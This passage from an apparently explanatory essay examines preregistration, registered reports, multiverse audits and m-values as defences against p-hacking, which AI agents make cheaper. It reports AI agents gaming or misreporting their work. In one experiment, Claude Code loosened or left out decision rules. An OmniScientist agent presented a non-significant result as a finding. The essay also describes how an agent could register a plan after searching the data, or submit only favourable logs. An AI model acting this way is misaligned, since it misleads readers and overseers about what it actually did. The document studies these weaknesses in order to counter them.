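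Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success too.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop, because much else changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit. The institute also became more closely involved in running the trials.

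The later trials were also less likely to measure something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to improve than survival. About half of the early trials did so, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This does not explain the gap in success rates, because among trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, roughly half of the early ones succeeded, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

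The timing of registration is another weakness. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Most researchers therefore registered after their trials had begun, though perhaps before they had seen any results.

### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

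Researchers choose which format to use, so the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. For example, someone who wants to recheck a doubtful finding has good reason to choose a registered report, which would lower the prior probability that hypotheses tested in that format are true.

The 96% figure for ordinary papers is implausible even without a comparison. If every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of the results would be positive. Reaching 96% without selection would require nearly all the hypotheses to be true and nearly perfect power. Some selection must therefore have shaped the ordinary papers, but the comparison cannot separate p-hacking from journals' rejection of negative results, because registered reports guard against both.

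### Plans in economics

*Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of registering a trial from the effect of having a pre-analysis plan. It used 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals to estimate how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one.

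| Trials | Articles | Advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered, with an analysis plan | 44 | 1.38 times |
| Preregistered, without a plan | 39 | 2.09 times |

Registration alone made almost no difference. Among preregistered trials, those with a plan had a smaller share of results just above the 5% significance threshold, by about 10 percentage points.

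Many registrations were too vague to constrain the researchers. Some listed outcomes as broad as "health outcomes". About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles used outcomes that were not in the registration, and eight articles reported no registered outcome. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if the researchers had registered it before it ended. Only 29 articles met the stricter standard of registration before the trial began.

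The evidence for plans is weaker than the table suggests. Trials with plans had less bunching than registered trials without them, but not significantly less than unregistered trials. Researchers choose whether to write a plan, and careful researchers may be more likely to write one. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory. They also describe this part of their analysis as exploratory because they had not preregistered it.

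### When the data already exist

Most of this evidence comes from experiments, where researchers have to wait for their data. But anyone can download existing data such as the NHANES health survey or, with a subscription, the standard databases of stock returns. An agent could fit a hundred specifications to the survey data, register a plan for the best one, and then run that plan on the same data. The planned test would be certain to succeed, and readers would see a dated plan with a precise hypothesis and a matching result.

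Honest researchers have a milder form of the same problem. An economist who has read decades of papers on stock returns already knows roughly which signals worked, and a language model trained on those papers contains much the same information. Registering a plan for old data still prevents researchers from changing the analysis afterwards, but it cannot show that nobody looked at the data beforehand.

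Researchers who use regular surveys can avoid this problem by registering before the next release. Anyone who had registered a hypothesis about depression before September 2024 could have tested it on the NHANES data that came out that month. Data providers could also withhold the outcome variables until researchers file a plan. In finance, a researcher can register a strategy today and test it on future returns, but confirming a strategy of ordinary strength would take decades.

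### Preregistering for the next model

Some researchers now use language models to produce their data, for example by labelling thousands of texts. The texts already exist, so a researcher can keep rewording her instructions to the model until the labels support her hypothesis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that she register her instructions, her analysis and a rule for choosing a future model. She then runs the study on the first eligible model that a company releases after she registers, so she cannot have tuned her instructions to it.

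They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 combinations of instructions and settings, on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, the models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, and a combination counted as a successful p-hack if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. In the other, the models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common.

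| Task | Successful p-hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |

The team also preregistered its own experiment in March 2026. Six of the seven p-hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The 53% threshold is easy to reach by chance, and about 24% of all the diary runs reached it, so these were mostly small p-hacks. Among combinations that had succeeded once, 27% succeeded again on the next model, so choosing a combination because it had worked before gave almost no advantage. Preregistration should remove that advantage, but it did not make chance results any rarer.

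The wait is short, with a median of about ten days between releases. But the method works only when the model produces the measurements. If a newer model runs a registered script on the same stock returns, for example, it will get the same answer as the old one.

### Searching first and registering everything

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) deals with a related kind of research, behavioural experiments on AI agents. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number seen earlier. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

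The economist John Horton and colleagues questioned the value of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because expense no longer limits how much researchers can search for a result. Horton and colleagues' argument is stronger where a sceptic can cheaply collect new data by questioning the model again. It does not apply to a health survey, where repeating the analysis on the same data only reproduces any chance finding.

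Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work and whether early results shaped the hypothesis, to discourage them from searching for a result first and registering later. Vaccaro acknowledges that a dishonest researcher can lie. The template also allows plans with several stages, provided the researcher states in advance how each result will determine the next step. This could suit AI research assistants, which normally choose each test after seeing the result of the previous one.

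Agents could also register every hypothesis they can think of. If an agent files 1,000 plans to test effects that do not exist, about 50 of the tests will be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If only those results become papers, every paper will report a false finding, even though its plan was genuine.

Stricter tests for each hypothesis do not fully prevent false discoveries. In *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, Sekeres considers a journal that checks every reasonable analysis of a submitted hypothesis. Even if each false hypothesis has a 0.1% chance of passing, a researcher who tests 1,000 independent false hypotheses has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes.

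A public registry would help readers count the failures, as long as they can tell which plans came from the same search. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF, another registry, makes plans public after an embargo. But an agent could reword its plans or spread them across registries. Registered reports prevent journals from publishing only the successes, although someone would have to review all 1,000 plans.

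### Plans written as code

AI could also make preregistration stricter. An agent can write the whole analysis as a program, including the rules for excluding data and deciding whether the hypothesis has passed. The researcher registers the program and runs it unchanged when the data arrive. This would prevent the vagueness that Brodeur and colleagues found.

The agent can try the program on simulated data first. *Why I like preregistration* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes the benefit of this kind of planning, which is that it shows whether an analysis can recover an effect of known size. Before recruiting any pupils, the inventor would learn that 200 in each group are too few to detect a 2-point effect reliably.

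Experiments on AI analysts suggest that such plans would help, within limits. Miao and colleagues' agents diverged only after seeing results, so a plan fixed before the first round would have prevented much of the disagreement. But written plans gave little protection in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, where Claude Code often omitted or loosened the decision rule. To prevent this, a registered program would have to apply the rule itself, without leaving the conclusion to the agent.

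Agents could also compare finished papers with their plans. Brodeur and colleagues did this by hand for 4,893 estimates, with at least two people checking each one. An agent could do the first check of every paper a journal receives. This would catch changes made after registration, but not a search that came before it. Some changes are improvements, so a discrepancy is a reason to look more closely rather than proof of p-hacking.

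Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek's *ACORN* (2026) offers a checklist that could reveal some earlier searching. The agent uses the project's conversation history to draft a report on what it did, who made each decision, any preregistration and how much flexibility the analysis allowed. The researchers then correct and approve the report. It would not show any searching they did in a separate conversation and left out.

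### Whether preregistration is necessary or sufficient

Pham and Oh stated the main objection in the title of a 2021 article, *Preregistration Is Neither Sufficient nor Necessary for Good Science*. The formula for the false discovery rate shows why preregistration is not sufficient. In the earlier example with a 10% prior, replacing ten hidden tries with one planned test cuts the share of significant findings that are false from 78% to 36%. If the prior is 1%, that share is 86% even when researchers preregister every test and follow every plan. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, responding to other critics, said that a weak theory is still weak after a transparent test.

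A finding can be convincing without preregistration if it passes a single test on an untouched holdout dataset. The department adds that strong theories may need preregistration less, because they are hard to adjust to fit a result.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021) accept both points but reply that they apply equally to random assignment. Researchers can learn the truth without randomising, and a randomised trial can still be bad. Simmons and colleagues argue that preregistration nevertheless makes research more credible, as random assignment does.

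In a rejoinder, *On Not Confusing the Tree of Trustworthy Statistics with the Greater Forest*, Pham and Oh support selective use of preregistration but prefer open data and materials, which they argue provide most of the same benefits and also help prevent fraud. Open data make invented numbers and coding errors easier to detect, but they do not reveal how many analyses a researcher tried, as the NHANES papers on depression illustrate.

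## Disclosing and auditing every analysis

Readers can find out what else a researcher tried only if she reports every analysis or someone else runs the alternatives. Both used to take too much work to be routine. AI agents have made them practical, but they have also made the evidence that journals currently ask for easier to produce and therefore less convincing.

### What robustness checks used to cost

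Economists usually publish a result with robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with changes such as different control variables or a shorter sample. These checks persuade readers partly because they take effort. A researcher with a false finding might once have needed months to find 50 versions of the analysis that supported it.

Nic Fishman, a statistician at Harvard, and Gabriel Sekeres, an economist at Cornell, modelled what happens when that effort disappears. In their 2026 working paper, a journal announces its rule in advance. A researcher starts without knowing how good her hypothesis is. She pays for one test at a time, decides when to stop, and shows the editor only the results she likes.

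In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, the blogger dyb summarises the paper's estimates. An AI agent reproduced a published analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest human reanalysis in a replication project took 40 hours, so testing became about 172 times faster. The economics papers in the sample reported a median of 50 regressions. If 50 passing checks used to keep the false discovery rate at 5%, a journal would now have to ask for about 7,000.

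Fishman and Sekeres use the figure of 7,000 to illustrate why counting checks no longer works, not to propose a rule for journals. The figure depends on a single timing comparison and on a model fitted to 103 papers. The model classes 62% of these papers as having no effect, but the t-statistics in that group centre on about 1.6, so some of them probably contain real but weak effects.

A journal could instead keep asking for a few results but tighten the significance threshold, say from p = 0.05 to p = 0.005. A researcher running independent tests of an effect that does not exist would then need about 200 attempts to get one significant result, up from 20. But if each attempt costs 172 times less, all 200 would cost about as much as one did before. The journal could tighten the threshold again each time costs fall, but it would still see only the best results of an increasingly long search.

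An editor learns more from a report that lists more analyses. Suppose 5% of analyses succeed when a hypothesis is false and 50% succeed when it is true. An editor who saw a complete list of 1,000 independent analyses could then be almost certain whether the hypothesis was true. Fishman and Sekeres prove that, in their model, requiring more passing results always works better than raising the threshold, and that the required number must grow in proportion to how many tests a researcher can run.

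An earlier model seems to favour the stricter threshold. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) finds that journals should relax their threshold as research becomes more expensive, which implies a stricter threshold when research costs less. However, the basic version of the model deals with whether a researcher will carry out a given study at all, and leaves out the possibility that she ran a thousand analyses and submitted one.

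### Checks the author chooses and checks the editor chooses

In his later note on editorial screening, Sekeres distinguishes checks the author selects from checks the editor draws at random. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of favouring a false hypothesis and a 50% chance of favouring a true one, one hypothesis in ten is true, and the journal asks for three favourable tests. How strongly those three tests support the hypothesis depends on how many the author ran to find them.

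| Tests the author ran | Chance that a false hypothesis yields three favourable tests | Probability that a qualifying hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 90% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 60% |
| 50 | 46% | 19% |
| 100 | 88% | 11% |

The submitted paper looks the same in every row. With enough tests, the probability that the hypothesis is true falls back to the editor's initial 10%.

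Now suppose the editor ignores the author's checks and picks tests at random from a list of all the reasonable ones. One favourable result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 53%, two raise it to 92% and three to 99%. In general, r favourable results multiply the odds by (β/α)^r, here 10^r, however long the author searched. Each unfavourable result multiplies the odds by (1 − β)/(1 − α), or 0.53.

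Requiring all three tests to succeed would reject seven out of eight true hypotheses. A larger audit with a lower pass mark works much better. If the editor draws 20 tests and requires at least six to succeed, about 98% of true hypotheses and only 0.03% of false ones pass.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, which Sekeres calls a failing of the analysis. Fishman and Sekeres allow each test to resemble the one before it, but they estimate that this resemblance is weak and fades along the sequence. Specifications fitted to the same dataset can also reflect the same chance patterns, and this similarity does not fade. If every pair of specifications had a correlation of 0.5, averaging the results of 7,000 would be about as informative as averaging two independent ones. An audit can therefore show that an author picked an unusual specification, but a chance pattern in the data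 may appear under most of the alternatives too. Only new data can show that the pattern arose by chance, and *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* predicts that AI will increase the supply of plausible papers much faster than researchers can collect data to replicate them.

Sekeres also assumes that someone fixes the list of reasonable tests before anyone sees the results. If the author writes the list afterwards, she can leave out the tests that fail, and drawing from it at random achieves nothing. The list has to include the alternatives a reasonable sceptic would raise and leave out tests of different claims, since failing one of those would not count against the paper.

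Fishman and Sekeres propose to build such lists with AI. One agent writes out every reasonable specification, and another checks and edits the list. A program runs the listed specifications only after this step, and records the output in a form that reveals later changes. The researcher therefore commits to the whole range of specifications instead of preregistering a single analysis. In a trial on 39 economics papers, most of the t-statistics that the agents reproduced were within 0.5 of those from independent human reanalyses.

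As with registered plans, an author can still test many hypotheses and submit only the one that passes.

### 324 finance papers

Multiverse analysis means running all or many defensible specifications and reporting every result. Researchers developed it years before AI agents existed, but a person had to think of and program the alternatives. Jessica Hullman (2026) points out in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that anyone can now have a coding agent reproduce a paper's analysis and add variations.

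The largest such exercise in finance, Gao and Xiao's *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (November 2026), examined 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event, such as a change in the law, that affects some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. In one, American regulators suspended restrictions on short selling for a selected group of stocks. Dozens of papers have used that event to study different outcomes.

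The agents worked through each paper in a fixed order.

1. They looked for the authors' data and code. They found some for only 20 papers, so they rebuilt most datasets from the original sources.
2. They estimated the paper's main result with its own specification.
3. One agent listed every choice that could affect the result. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options between them.
4. Another agent rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It chose the four to eight choices it considered most consequential and combined all their valid and questionable options. It also fixed the method for calculating p-values.
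5. Only then did an agent estimate the combinations, typically 192 per paper. A separate agent checked the code.

A specification supported the paper's claim if the effect had the published direction and a p-value below 0.10.

| Papers | Number | Average share of specifications that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All that reported an effect | 304 | 25% |
| Main estimate reproduced | 128 | 41% |
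| Main estimate not reproduced | 176 | 14% |
| Reported no effect | 16 | 7% |

Across all the specifications for papers that reported an effect, 25% supported the claim, 43% had the published direction but were not significant, and 32% had the opposite direction. For 23% of these papers, no specification supported the claim.

A real effect fails many tests when power is low, so the 25% does not mean that three-quarters of the findings are false. If every specification had a 41% chance of detecting a real effect, the average share of specifications supporting a claim would be 41% even if every claim were true. A high share does not prove a claim either, because all the specifications use much the same data.

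Errors in the rebuilt datasets also lowered the figures. The agents reproduced 15 of 18 main estimates when they had the authors' materials, but only 39% of the rest. When they failed to reproduce an estimate, the number of observations usually differed from the published one.

Poor reconstruction is not the whole explanation, though. In their earlier study of AI analysts, Gao and Xiao also audited ten management-journal papers using the papers' replication files, and reproduced the original estimates in all of them. The share of valid specifications that kept the published direction with p < 0.05 still ranged from zero to 78%. The share was below 20% for six of the ten papers, even counting only the better-supported claim when a paper had two.

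Among the finance papers that the agents reproduced, results weakened as the specification moved away from the published one. The published specification supported the claim in 81% of cases under the auditor's method for p-values. Support fell to 64% with one choice changed and to 47% with three or more. One would expect this decline if authors had searched for favourable specifications, but also if they had chosen the best specification for good reasons and the alternatives were noisier.

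Other audits were more favourable. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), human researchers rechecked 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code, and 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) used AI to vary the analyses in medical papers and flagged major effects on the results in only 55 of 579 findings it had fully reproduced. The studies chose papers differently and used different standards, so the gap between 25% and 72% does not measure how much worse finance research is.

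### Whether the alternatives are any good

The main objection to these audits is that an agent can produce bad specifications as easily as good ones. Suppose half the specifications are sound, and 80% of those support a claim, while the rest are so noisy that only 10% support it. The reported share would be 45%, and the claim would look fragile because of specifications that no careful researcher would use. Bad specifications can also make a false claim look robust, for example if they all ignore the same confounder.

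Gao and Xiao's agents excluded the 21% of options they rated invalid but could keep the 27% they rated questionable. The auditor also varied the choices it considered most consequential, which should make results look more fragile than varying choices at random would. It sometimes rejected the option used in the original paper. When another agent restored those options, average support rose only from 23% to 26%, so unfair exclusions explain little of the result. Coding errors may explain more, since serious problems remained unresolved in 69 of the 324 papers.

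Human reviewers do not apply a consistent standard either. The experts who checked analyses from the belief experiment by Miao and colleagues often disagreed with each other, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on only 28 of 40. Two editors could therefore consider different tests reasonable for the same paper and reach different verdicts.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to automatic rejection on this kind of evidence. She distinguishes basic integrity checks, such as whether citations exist and stated results can be reproduced, from judgements of scientific quality. A paper with invented citations clearly fails a basic requirement, but one whose result holds in 40% of specifications may have found a real effect that only a precise method can detect. Gao and Xiao also warn that if referees expect a result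 to survive every check, authors may report only the checks that pass.

An audit is more useful when it identifies the choices that most affect the result, because readers can then ask which option is right. In 16% of the finance papers that reported an effect, a single choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half the specifications under one option and in no more than 10% under another.

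### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic that compares a reported result with the alternatives. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result as extreme. The m-value, short for multiverse value, keeps the data fixed and asks how often another defensible analysis would:

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

Here t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn from the defensible ones. Doubling the smaller tail puts the m-value on the same scale as a two-sided p-value. If 2% of defensible analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.04.

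Nobody has a complete list of defensible analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate the distribution with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. To test whether immigration reduces support for welfare, they ran 20 agents with a pro-immigration belief, 20 with an anti-immigration belief and 20 with no stated belief. They logged every specification the agents fitted and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. The whole set cost about $100, and anyone can use it as a comparison for any number of published results on the same question.

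The middle 95% of the agents' results had Z-statistics from −5.3 (strong evidence that immigration reduces support) to 2.9 (fairly strong evidence that it increases support). The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from one analysis. A confidence interval in a paper on this question would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

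Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams. If people reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human ones had m-values below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents'. One team's Z-statistic of −12.2 had an m-value of 0.03, which means that about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative.

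Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting. The excess could also arise if people use a wider range of methods than agents do. About 20% of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, and Gao and Xiao also found that agents explore a narrower range than people. The results did not depend much on which company made the agents, since using a reference set built with Codex led to the same conclusion at the 0.05 threshold for 93% of the human results. But agents from different companies may overlook the same methods.

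A result with a low m-value is unusual but not necessarily wrong. If only one analyst in fifty thinks to control for an important confounder, the best analysis will have a low m-value. A high m-value does not show that a result is true, because a chance pattern in the data may appear in most analyses. The m-value is most informative alongside the p-value. When both are low, the result depends heavily on one analyst's choices.

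### Reporting norms

Audits of this kind reconstruct the analyses a researcher might have run, but a reporting norm would have researchers disclose what they actually did. The ACORN checklist from Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek has 17 core items and 5 optional ones. An agent drafts the answers and the researchers approve them. The items cover who made each decision, which agents and instructions the researchers used, how they verified the output, and what others need to reproduce it. Completed checklists are machine-readable, so other researchers could combine thousands of them to study how scientists use AI.

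The checklist follows the AI policies of seven large publishers, which should make it easier to adopt. But a summary of analytical flexibility is much less informative than a list of every specification with its result, and sharing the conversation transcripts is optional. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek themselves note that authors often fail to report AI use even where publishers require it.

Software can enforce some honesty in reporting while the agent is still working. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI research system in which ordinary code compares each draft with the record of the run and sends it back if a check fails. Over 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections concerned the selection of results, and only one concerned a number that the agent could not trace to any output. In a typical selection failure, the agent had run many analyses, one was not significant, and the draft still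 presented it as a finding. Code can catch this only because the system keeps the failed analyses, and an author who controls the software could switch the checks off.

### What a journal's approval is worth

Journals already use AI to check submissions. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reported in March that several of the top five economics journals were trying Refine, a tool that looks for errors in papers. One of Refine's creators said it found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed.

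Authors can use the same tools. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models an automatic screen that authors can run before they submit. They fix whatever the screen would flag, which raises the paper's score but doesn't improve the research. If the fixes are easy enough, every paper passes. An audit of specifications has a similar weakness. Gao and Xiao put the cost of their audits of ten papers at tens of dollars per paper. If an audit costs $30 and a false hypothesis has a 1% chance of passing, an author who audits false hypotheses until one passes would spend about $3,000 on average.

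Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, divide a journal's approval into technical validation, which AI can increasingly do, and a judgement by accountable people that the work is original and important. They show that this judgement can encourage the wrong kind of effort. Suppose an hour of research raises a paper's chance of acceptance by two percentage points, and an hour of polishing raises it by one. If AI makes polishing three times as productive, an hour of it adds three points, and authors gain more from polishing than from research even though reviewers have not changed their standards. Bichler and Gopal therefore recommend review forms that assess the contribution separately from the writing when polishing takes little effort.

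Their model also shows how a journal could lose its credibility. Suppose it accepts 50 sound papers a year and mistakenly accepts 1% of worthless ones. The share of its papers that are sound is 83% if it receives 1,000 worthless submissions, but 33% if it receives 10,000. Acceptance is then worth less to good researchers, who may submit elsewhere. This lowers the share further, and in the model the decline can become a sudden collapse.

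Reading the text more carefully may not help much. Bichler and Gopal describe a trial in which AI agents produced 936 studies and founded their own journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. Editors can no longer judge a paper by the effort it took, either. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models an editor who offers closer review in return for more extensive papers, on the assumption that weaker researchers will find the extra work too burdensome. When drafting takes less effort, this requirement is less effective at separating weaker researchers from stronger ones. Auditors who rerun the analysis at least examine something other than the writing.

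### Who would pay and who would keep the logs

Auditing 1,000 submissions a year at $30 each would cost $30,000. The human replication teams that Gao and Xiao cite took an average of 13 working days per article, so the saving is large. Someone would still have to decide whether the alternatives were reasonable and whether a failure mattered, which is harder to automate.

Authors could pay for audits through submission fees, which would also discourage people from submitting hundreds of papers. But fees would be hardest on researchers without grants, and an auditor whom authors choose and pay has a reason to be lenient. Journals would have less of a conflict of interest, but one that pays for thorough audits might lose authors to one that does not. dyb's summary raises the possibility of a shared clearinghouse, which would spare each journal from building its own system. Funders could pay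 for it and require the researchers they support to use it.

Logs are the harder problem because authors can choose which ones to submit. At the Philadelphia Fed, Shin logged the agents' searches, so readers can see how much searching went into each forecasting method. That record is credible because Shin set out to study the search. An ordinary author could explore the data in one session, start a new one, and submit only the second log. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can prove that nobody has altered a log since its creation, but it can't prove that no other logs exist.

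The companies that run the models hold records of many of these sessions, but the records contain private material, and a researcher can switch companies or run an open model on her own computer. But a data provider that requires every analysis to run on its own servers could record each one automatically, including those run before the official plan. Nobody can keep a complete record of the analyses of a public survey such as NHANES, because anyone can download the data.
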